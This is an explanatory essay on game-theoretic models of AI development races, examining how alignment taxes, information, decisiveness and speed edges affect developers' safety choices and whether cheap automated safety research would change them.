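# Whether Cheap Automated Safety Research Lets AI Developers Stay Safe in a Race

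## The cost of safety and why a race punishes it

An AI race is a competition among developers, usually companies and sometimes states, to be first with a more capable AI system. The winner may gain revenue, military advantage or influence over how others use the technology. In mathematical models of such races, competing developers tend to take less care than would be good for all of them, because each would have to give up something that a less careful rival keeps. By 2026, however, AI systems could do some safety research at a small fraction of the price of human researchers. Whether these savings change the result depends on what developers give up by taking care.

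### Races, leads and two kinds of research

A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival needs to reach where the developer is now. A developer with a four-month lead can lose up to four months to safety work and still be first, provided the rival does not speed up in the meantime.

Capability research makes AI systems more capable, for instance at writing software or planning long tasks. Safety research looks for ways to keep them from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which aims to make a system do what its developers and users intend. The boundary between capability and safety work is unclear in places. Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to draw it in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, as a basis for limiting the computing power (compute) that companies spend on capabilities. They concluded that no classification could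 track exactly which activities end up improving capabilities, and they preferred to count some harmless work as capability research rather than let capability research be classified as something else.

People inside the companies describe the competitive pressure as strong. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A chief executive has an interest in presenting the company as careful, so this claim deserves some caution. If it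 is accurate, a developer under pressure can still give up some revenue or commercial lead for safety, and the models have to account for how much.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is whatever a developer gives up to make its AI safe, such as money, labour, compute, performance or time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses to it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination among them. The other is to reduce the tax through technical work.

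Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (January 2023 or earlier) divides these taxes in the way most useful for studying races. Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates development taxes, performance taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

Development taxes are what a developer spends to align a model, in researchers' time, compute, and payment to the people whose judgments serve as training data. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guesses that aligning it cost roughly 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same effort would be a smaller share of the development cost of a larger, more expensive model.

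Developers could otherwise use the compute that goes to safety for capability research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives one of the few available figures, Anthropic's own estimate of 6% for the week of July 13 to 20. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that this share understates its effort if safety research needs less compute than training frontier models. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much labour or time the company gives to safety.

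Performance taxes arise when the safer model does worse at something customers want. The first InstructGPT did worse than before on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Leike proposes measuring such losses by the extra compute a model needs on each run to regain its former performance. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one uses twice the compute, a tax of 100 percent. For a model that must produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent, but counting only the extra compute, as in the first case, gives 30 percent.

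The second case also shows that the safety tax need not apply to everything the model does. The essay *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive safeguards for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. If these tasks were exactly 1 percent and safeguards made them ten times as expensive, the total cost would rise by 9 percent. The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, which may be hard.

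The performance tax can even be negative, meaning that safety work makes a model better. People comparing answers to prompts from OpenAI's users preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original was not trained to be helpful. Even in a race, developers have reason to do safety work that customers value, but they have less reason to take precautions that customers do not notice or do not like.

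Time-to-deployment taxes are the calendar time between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release. InstructGPT-style alignment training is sequential: developers collect prompts and example answers, train on them, collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, use its scores to train the first model further, and then have people evaluate the result. Each step may need several attempts. OpenAI took about nine months to do this for GPT-3, and by the time of Leike's essay it could produce a fairly good model in three by reusing code and data. Leike warns against assuming that this improvement will continue. Speeding up the current procedure doesn't shorten the development of new techniques, which more capable models will need at some point, especially once their work becomes too difficult for people to check.

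### Why each developer cuts back

Leike argues that if several companies start with equally capable models and one accepts a performance tax, customers who care about the affected capability can move to a competitor. Switching is easy for businesses that rent access to a model, so even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive. Leike cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. The products also differed in other ways, as Leike concedes. A monopolist would also dislike the tax, since each day of delay means a day without sales, but it would not lose customers to a less careful rival.

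Rules that bound every developer equally would remove much of this disadvantage, but in February 2026 they were mostly missing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some practices into law.

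In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, such that no participant would do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the participants.

Suppose two equally able developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 units, and each can take care or hurry. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins nine times out of ten. A careful winner builds a safe system, but a hurried winner has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that makes the prize worthless. The table shows the average gain for A, then for B.

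| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 50, 50 | 10, 72 |
| **A hurries** | 72, 10 | 40, 40 |

If B takes care, A gets 72 by hurrying (a 90 percent chance of winning, times an 80 percent chance of no catastrophe, times 100) and 50 by taking care. If B hurries, A gets 40 by hurrying and 10 by taking care. A therefore hurries in either case. B reasons the same way, so the only equilibrium is for both to hurry. Each gets 40 instead of the 50 they would get if both took care, and the world faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe.

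A sane developer would presumably count a catastrophe as worse than zero, so suppose each developer also loses 500 units if one happens, whoever causes it. Against a careful rival, hurrying now yields an average loss of 18, while taking care still yields a gain of 50, so A takes care. Against a hurried rival, A loses 60 on average by hurrying and 80 by taking care, because the rival will probably win and create the danger anyway. There are now two equilibria: both developers take care, or both hurry. Fear of a catastrophe is enough to keep two careful developers careful, but if both are hurrying, it gives neither a reason to slow down first. *Pacing the Frontier* describes a similar position.

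Real developers choose how much safety to aim for, rather than choosing between full safety and none. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model of this choice from a joint paper with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu. Each developer in the model divides its spending between safety, which determines the probability of disaster, and performance, which determines how competitive it is. The model measures the safety tax in spending, whereas the table above measures it in speed.

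### How a monthly hazard adds up

The 20 percent in the example is a single risk at the end of the race. Other models spread the danger over time using a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The overall probability is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards and e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The result is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier months. Over two years the same hazard gives about 21 percent. A 20 percent risk within one year corresponds to a hazard of nearly 1.9 percent a month.

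By the same formula, a hazard of half a percent a month for two years adds up to 0.12, the same total as 1 percent a month for one year. A developer that doubles the length of a dangerous period therefore reduces the total risk only if it also cuts the average hazard by more than half. Extra months help when people use them to learn how to make the systems safer, or when the months come before the dangerous systems exist.

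### Cheap labour or lost time

These different costs lead to two views of automated safety research. The first is that AI labour makes safety so cheap that even a hard-pressed developer will buy it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of their automated researchers at roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for human ones. Anthropic's announcement of the study (2026) leans towards this view. It presents automation as increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace, but it does not claim that competing developers will buy enough safety research.

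Leike's essay gives an arithmetic argument for the first view. AI systems that do alignment research inside a company don't have to compete for customers, so they can be much less efficient than a commercial product. Suppose the research for a new generation of models uses compute worth 1 percent of that generation's development cost, and safety measures on the AI systems doing it add 1,000 percent to the cost of the research. The total is then 11 percent of the development cost. This works if each generation needs a fixed amount of research and the tax does not grow much from one generation to the next. Alternatively, a single discovery might solve the problem for good, in which case people would only need to raise enough money for it in time. The essay *safety tax functions* treats both patterns as cases of a tax that varies with how capable the technology is, so the tax could be high during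 one stretch of development and low afterwards.

On the second view, developers lose races through delay, and safety work still takes time when the labour is nearly free. Some of it may have to be done in sequence, so more workers would not speed it up. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow capability research so that risk prevention has time to keep up, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, even with AI accelerating the safety research. Leike also partly holds this view. He has written that the time-to-deployment tax still matters for automated research, because if alignment falls behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down, which is very difficult to coordinate.

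The two-developer example can represent either view. Suppose first that safety work costs only money and leaves the odds of winning even. Whatever its rival does, a careful developer then expects 50 units minus the cost of its safety work, and a hurried one expects 40. Each developer therefore does the safety work if it costs less than 10 units. If labour were the only expense, a programme that cost 30 units at $150 an hour would cost 0.8 units at $4 an hour, and both developers would take care without any agreement.

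In the original table, by contrast, care costs no money. The developers hurry because care lowers their chance of winning against a hurried rival from 50 percent to 10, so cheaper labour would help only if it also shortened the work. With a prize of 100 and no further loss from a catastrophe, care is the better choice whatever the rival does only if a careful developer keeps more than a 40 percent chance of winning against a hurried one. So the hourly price of research cannot settle the dispute by itself. Do the race models count the money spent on care or the time it takes, and which of the two does automation reduce?

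## A one-shot race in which safety gets cheaper

Much of the later work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, the team with the highest score builds the first AI, and choosing more safety lowers a team's score. The race is one-shot, meaning that each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot revise it later. The model measures what a team gives up for safety in points rather than dollars or months, but the score represents how fast a team finishes, so it is closer to time than to money.

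### The model

Each of n teams has a capability c, which reflects how quickly it could build the AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.4 scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.6.

The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In this example, the less able team wins and the risk is 90 percent. The risk would have been 60 percent if the more able team had won. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner's AI is deployed.

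A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between teams (not the constant 2.718 from the hazard formula). Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues associate a large μ with races that depend mainly on skill, where a team gains little by skipping precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If μ is 1, complete safety lowers a team's score by as much as the difference in capability between the most and least capable possible teams.

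### How much safety the teams choose

The Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, not even their own. They are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its expected payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by ε × es/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en).

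Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Cutting safety changes who wins only when the strongest rival is barely ahead, and it adds risk whenever the team would have won anyway. Balancing these effects gives e(n − 1)s = c(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = c/(en − e + 1). Capable teams take more care than weak ones because they will probably win without cutting safety.

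If everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which would give it about s − Δ instead of the (1 − e)s it gets by losing. It has no reason to do so as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e and wins. With maximal enmity (e = 1), the leader can give up its whole lead for safety but no more, like the developer in the previous section that could lose up to four months. With e = 0.5, it can give up twice its lead, because the runner-up would rather let a fairly safe leader win than take a larger risk itself.

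The overall probability of disaster is the winner's risk averaged over all possible draws of capability. Safety never exceeds 1 in these formulas.

| Capabilities the teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Only their own | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), or (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) if μ ≥ en − e + 1 |
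| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) if μ ≥ e |

Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability.

### Adding a tax rate

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. To let this reduction shrink, we add a tax rate τ, so that each unit of safety lowers the score by τ units and a team's score is c − τs. The original model is the special case τ = 1.

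Dividing every score by τ turns it into c/τ − s and leaves the order of the teams unchanged, so the same team wins with the same safety and everyone gets the same payoff. The rescaled capability c/τ is uniformly distributed between 0 and μ/τ. This is the original race with μ/τ in place of μ, so all the formulas above hold with that substitution. Dividing τ by ten, so that a given level of safety lowers a team's score by a tenth as much, has the same effect as making the range of capabilities ten times wider.

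The next table gives the probability of disaster, in percent, for five teams with e = 1 and μ = 1. These values are arbitrary, so the percentages illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Tax rate τ | No capabilities known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 1/5 | 0 | 17 | 39 |
| 1/10 | 0 | 0.5 | 22 |
| 1/100 | 0 | almost 0 | 2.5 |

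If teams cannot see each other's capabilities, making safety ten times cheaper removes nearly all the risk from a race that would otherwise end in disaster four times out of five. This supports the hope that cheap safety research will make races safe, and it doesn't require teams to become more altruistic or sign an agreement.

Lowering the tax rate τ works so well because teams don't respond by giving up less score for safety. With public information, the leader chooses safety s = Δ/(τe), so the score it gives up, τs, is Δ/e whatever the tax rate. If the tax rate falls to a tenth of its value, the leader gives up the same score as before and gets ten times as much safety, up to a limit of 1. The same is true when teams know less. Real developers might behave differently, as teams do in some later models.

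### Why close rivals keep some risk alive

With public information, even a hundredfold reduction in τ, to 1/100, leaves a risk of about 2.5 percent. The leader can be completely safe only if its lead in capability is at least τe. At τ = 1/10 the required lead is 0.1, and the gap between the two most capable of five teams is smaller than this in 41 percent of races. The average risk in those races is 53 percent, which makes the risk across all races 22 percent. At τ = 1/100 the required lead is 0.01, and only 5 percent of races are closer than that, but their average risk is still about 50 percent.

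Cheaper safety thus makes dangerous races rarer without making the closest ones much safer. Two equally able leaders take no precautions, however small the tax, because either could guarantee a win by being slightly less careful than the other. When τ is small, the overall risk is roughly neτ/(2μ). To reduce it to 1 percent with five teams, safety would have to become about 250 times cheaper.

Much less risk remains when teams know only their own capabilities. At τ = 1/10, a team chooses complete safety once its capability reaches 0.5. Since the most capable team always wins, the winner's capability is below 0.5 only if all five teams' capabilities are, which happens in 3 percent of races. The average risk in those races is only 17 percent. The general reason, according to Armstrong and colleagues, is that a winner with low capability requires every team to have low capability, while a close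 race requires only two teams to have similar capabilities.

Halving the enmity e lowers the risk exactly as much as halving the tax τ when capabilities are public or when nobody knows any of them, because in those two columns the risk depends on e and τ only through their product eτ. Bova and colleagues study one way to reduce enmity, a "windfall clause" under which developers promise part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the winner gives away half of the prize to causes that every developer values as much as its own victory, the effective enmity falls by half.

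### What the discount has to reach

Cheaper safety work matters in this model only if it lowers τ, which measures lost score. A safety team that works alongside capability research, without delaying a release or taking people or compute from that research, has a tax rate of zero whether its labour costs $150 or $4 an hour. The model leaves out this kind of labour, so making it cheaper cannot account for any of the improvement in the table.

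Other safety labour does lower a developer's score, for instance when the developer moves researchers off capability work. Suppose that such transfers make up a third of the tax and that the rest comes from waiting for tests to finish. If free automated labour eliminated the transfers, τ would fall from 1 to 2/3, and the risk with public information would fall from 83 percent to 75 percent. If labour made up nine-tenths of the tax, the risk would instead fall to 22 percent. The hourly prices that Chen, Wen and Kirchner compare would imply a τ of about 1/38 and a risk of about 6 percent, but only if the entire tax were labour and fell in proportion to its price. Models of repeated races represent the waiting directly through a speed edge, which is how many times faster a developer goes if it skips safety.

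The model also assumes that any team can choose complete safety (s = 1) and that the last unit of safety costs no more than the first. If the best known methods reached only 0.9, the risk could not fall below 10 percent, however little they cost. With public information and τ = 1/100, it would be 12 percent. As long as nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, making the known methods cheaper will not reduce the part of the risk that those methods cannot remove.

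Safety may also become harder to achieve as systems improve. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the formula s = A × X^α × p^(−θ), where s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, A is the productivity of safety work, X is the compute that a developer uses for safety, and p is the performance of its system. The exponent α governs how much safety improves with compute, and θ governs how strongly performance reduces it. If θ is 1 and X stays the same, a system with ten times the performance needs safety methods that are ten times as productive to keep the same odds, so a smaller gain in productivity from automated research would leave the developer less safe.

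Finally, everything in the extended model depends on the ratio μ/τ, so a smaller μ offsets a smaller τ. If the AI tools that cut τ to 1/10 also compressed the range of capabilities to a tenth, the risks would go back to 80, 83 and 83 percent. If they compressed it by half, the risks would be 0, 17 and 39 percent, as in the row for τ = 1/5. A tool that adds the same amount to every team's capability has no effect on μ, and one that mostly helps weaker teams reduces it. A tool that multiplies everyone's capability would increase μ and add to the effect of the smaller τ.

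It isn't clear which of these to expect. An article in the security and law publication Lawfare argues that developers rapidly copy, distil and reverse-engineer each other's AI knowledge, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. That would make close races more common. The research organisation RAND contrasts this kind of view, in which imitation and investment wear down early leads, with one in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, gives its first developer a lasting advantage.

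Jensen and colleagues found a related danger in helping weaker competitors. They solved their model numerically for developers that differ in how well they turn compute into performance. When raising performance greatly reduced safety, a subsidy that narrowed the gap between the developers led them to reduce safety. Subsidising the more productive developer was better, because it could then put more into safety.

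### Races that a small edge does not decide

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck also matters. A state with score k beats a rival with score k′ with probability exp(mk)/(exp(mk) + exp(mk′)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning. At m = 10, a lead of 0.1 gives a 73 percent chance, and at m = 100 the same lead makes victory almost certain. Armstrong and colleagues' model corresponds to the limit as m goes to infinity.

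Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that a more decisive race is riskier when states know no one's capabilities or only their own, unless the risk is already zero. For public capabilities, they proved only that an infinitely decisive race is riskier than one where m is close to zero. In their example with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is above about 6. Below that, states often discover that they are far apart and become more careful, which outweighs the added risk from states that discover they are close and cut corners.

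The 2.5 percent risk that remained after the hundredfold discount comes from the assumption that the tiniest edge always wins. If the tax rate τ also goes into the formula with decisiveness m, dividing the scores by τ changes m to mτ and μ to μ/τ. Cheaper safety then affects the choice of safety as a less decisive race would, because skipping a unit of safety adds less to a team's score and hence to its chance of winning. Two rivals with e = 1 both choose complete safety whenever mτ is at most 1, even if they know they are exactly equal. A tenfold discount is therefore enough to remove the risk at m = 10, and a hundredfold discount is enough at m = 100.

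It is hard to judge how decisive a race to advanced AI would be. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), suggests that decisiveness, m, is high if developers can reach advanced AI by adding computing power to known algorithms, and lower if they still have to find the right algorithm among many candidates.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions also affect the risk, each side bears the full burden of its own precautions while both benefit, so both take fewer. In the version where states know neither side's capabilities, if e = 1 and both sides' precautions count equally, each state chooses half as much safety as it otherwise would, unless it was already at the maximum. A discount would have to be twice as large to make up for this.

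### When safer technology invites bolder use

In the extended model, teams become safer when safety gets cheaper. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) describes a race in which competitors may instead respond by deploying more dangerous technology. Two states gradually move up through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning than the weaker one would, at a higher risk of disaster. At the third level, a state can deploy without risk.

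In one of their examples, enmity is low (0.3) and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the weaker version. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits but the leader deploys the weaker version, and if the laggard catches up both deploy the most powerful one. Below about 17 percent, they deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 would therefore make disaster more likely overall, because states that had been waiting would now deploy the most powerful version. Cutting the risk below 16 percent would make disaster less likely, because the states would already be deploying that version at every stage.

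This is risk compensation, in which actors offset part of a safety gain by behaving more dangerously. When enmity is higher, the states already act boldly even when deployment is riskier, so safety research is more likely to help. Where there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues choose the one with the lowest probability of disaster, so their example does not depend on the states being unlucky or coordinating badly.

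A related model by Trager and others lets developers trade safety against performance continuously. Modeling Cooperation, the research group that built an interactive version, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel the entire safety benefit of cheaper alignment, because companies deploy more capable systems at the same level of risk. Once companies reach a level of performance that they cannot practically exceed, further safety improvements do reduce the risk. The group considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would increase total risk, because that result needs restrictive assumptions. Losing some or all of the benefit is the more credible worry.

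Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about which races are most dangerous. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, a race with a clear leader can be riskier than a tie. The laggard gambles on technology it does not understand well, and would be more careful if it caught up. This cannot happen in Armstrong and colleagues' race with public information, where the leader always wins. If the laggard is so far behind that gambling would hardly help, it waits, and a clear lead is again safer than a tie.

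### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

A race score leaves out the possibility that safety and speed compete for the same money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between the two. In the model, speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the probability of catastrophe but delays AGI. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), each firm divides its resources only once, so this race too is one-shot.

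When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once achieved. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, as reported by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The firms in the previous section's example were in a similar position when both were hurrying.

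Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the same critical number, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than that.

Cheap safety labour is somewhat like a grant because it frees part of each firm's budget, and in a crowded market the firms might spend much of that saving on speed. Unlike a grant, however, it also gives each firm more safety for every unit of speed it gives up.

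## A repeated race in which delay matters more than expense

In the one-shot races of the previous section, an expensive safety programme and a slow one can look the same. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models expense and delay separately, in a repeated race where careful developers pay a fee every round and also move more slowly. Lowering the fee without changing the speed therefore represents cheap labour that doesn't shorten the work.

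### Rounds, prizes and setbacks

Two developers race to be the first to dominate some area of AI. Getting there takes W rounds of careful work, and the winner collects a large prize B. In every round the developers also share a smaller benefit b, the income from the products they have built so far.

In each round, a developer plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play costs c. Unsafe play is free and s times as fast, so a developer that always skips safety finishes in W/s rounds instead of W. (In the one-shot model, s and c stood for safety and capability. From here on, s is the speed edge and c is the cost of safety.) With a speed edge of 1.5, a project that takes twelve months without precautions takes eighteen with them.

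A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained, including the prize. If it plays unsafe in only half the rounds, that probability is halved. In the basic version, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. Others may also discover the unsafe work, with probability p_fo in each round, and the developer then earns nothing from its products in that round.

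A faster developer takes a larger share of each round's income. If one developer plays safe and the other unsafe, the safe one gets b/(s + 1) and the unsafe one gets sb/(s + 1). The table shows a developer's gain per round, before any prize or setback, for b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a follow-up on sanctions and rewards, starts from the same payoffs.

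| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Developer plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

### How strategies spread by imitation

The developers in this model tend to copy more successful developers instead of working out their best reply. They race each other in pairs within a population, usually of 100. From time to time, a developer with average gain f compares itself with another whose average gain is f′ and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f′ − f))), where β is the strength of imitation. At β = 0.1, this probability is 50 percent if their gains are equal and 73 percent if the other developer's gain is 10 units higher.

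Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. If this is rare, the new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before another one appears. Safe play is risk-dominant against unsafe play if it is more likely to spread from one developer to an entire unsafe population than unsafe play is to spread from one developer to an entire safe population. In a large population, this is true when safe play earns more than unsafe play against a rival who is equally likely to play either.

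Treating frontier AI companies as a large group of imitators is a rough approximation, because there are only a few of them and they plan ahead. But the criterion also suits a developer that plans ahead. If it had no idea what its rival would do, it would give both possibilities equal weight and make the same comparison.

### When the prize is near

In a near race, the prize is so close that its value per round, B/W, dwarfs everything else. In a typical example from Han and colleagues, B is 10,000 and W is 100, which makes the prize worth 100 units per round, while b is 4 and c is 1. Leaving out the small amounts gives these average gains per round:

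| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p_r) × sB/W | (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) |

Two safe developers finish together and split the prize. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and keeps the whole prize, unless it suffers a setback. The factor s appears because an unsafe developer needs fewer rounds, so the prize is worth more per round.

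Developers as a group do better if all of them are safe than if none are when B/(2W) is greater than (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). Cancelling B/(2W) leaves 1 > (1 − p_r)s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the collective threshold. To find out when safe play spreads, add up each row of the table. Safe play earns half a prize in total. Unsafe play earns a whole prize from a safe rival and half a prize from an unsafe one, which makes three halves, all multiplied by (1 − p_r)s. Safe play is therefore risk-dominant when 1 > 3(1 − p_r)s, or

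p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, this adoption threshold is 0.78, and the collective threshold is 0.33. Between the two, all the developers would be better off if everyone took care, but carelessness spreads. Han and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this: unsafe play takes over at p_r = 0.6, and the two safe strategies prevail at 0.9. Below 0.33, the developers gain on average if they all hurry, although this calculation ignores any harm to other people.

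With an adoption threshold as high as 0.78, safety spreads only if a developer that always skips it would lose everything nearly four times out of five. Conditional safety doesn't lower the threshold, because a developer that plays safe even once against an unsafe rival falls behind and, in this model, never catches up.

The cost c appears in neither formula, so if automation made safety work free but left its duration unchanged, developers in a near race would behave as before. Including the small amounts that the formulas omit changes little. In the example with 100 rounds and no detection, cutting c from 1 to 0.1 lowers the collective threshold from 0.338 to 0.326 and the adoption threshold from 0.775 to 0.767. The formulas also omit the probability of detection, because a developer caught in one round loses only that round's income, which is similarly small, and can still win the prize.

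This conclusion holds under several changes to the model. If a setback also hurts the rival, the thresholds in a near race stay the same, because a safe developer that has lost the race has little left to lose. The adoption threshold rises with more competitors, because an unsafe one is more likely to win. For five teams and s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.94.

The pattern of competition matters more. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play became markedly less common in nearly all the conditions tested. A regular grid, in which each developer competes with its four neighbours, made almost no difference. The first result gives some hope that a few well-connected developers could lead the others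 towards safety, but it has nothing to do with the price of safety work.

### Why a tiny speed edge is enough

Automated safety research could also shorten the work, which would lower s. The near-race formulas give the following thresholds:

| Speed edge s | Collective threshold | Adoption threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
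| 1 | about 0 | about 0 |

Speeding up safety work steadily strengthens the collective case for it, but the adoption threshold barely moves until the speed edge disappears completely, when it drops from 2/3 to almost nothing. If automation cut the extra time in the earlier example from six months to one, the speed edge would fall from 1.5 to about 1.08, and the adoption threshold from 0.78 to 0.69. The collective threshold would fall much further, from 0.33 to 0.08, so the range of risks in which developers should take care but don't would widen.

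The jump comes from the assumption that the faster developer wins the whole prize, whether it finishes a day or a year early. A safe and an unsafe developer finish together and share the prize only when s is exactly 1. The cost of safety is then the only reason to skip it, so c matters again. In the example with 100 rounds, both thresholds are about 0.02, and a tenfold cut in c lowers them to 0.002.

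Averaging gains over rounds also affects the numbers, because it makes finishing early valuable in itself. If developers cared only about their total gains, the collective threshold in a near race would be zero and the adoption threshold would be 2/3 for any edge above 1. Shortening the delay would then bring no benefit unless the delay was eliminated entirely.

Luck would soften the jump, much as it did in Emery-Xu and colleagues' one-shot race. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) explains that economists have built chance into many models of contests since the work of Gordon Tullock, and of Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen. If a tiny edge gives an unsafe developer a probability q of beating a safe one, instead of certainty, the adoption threshold is 1 − (3 − 2q)/(1 + 2q). This is the familiar 2/3 at q = 1, 0.40 at q = 0.75, and only about 0.10 at q = 0.55. The jump at s = 1 becomes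 a slope, and each month saved on safety work makes careful play somewhat more attractive.

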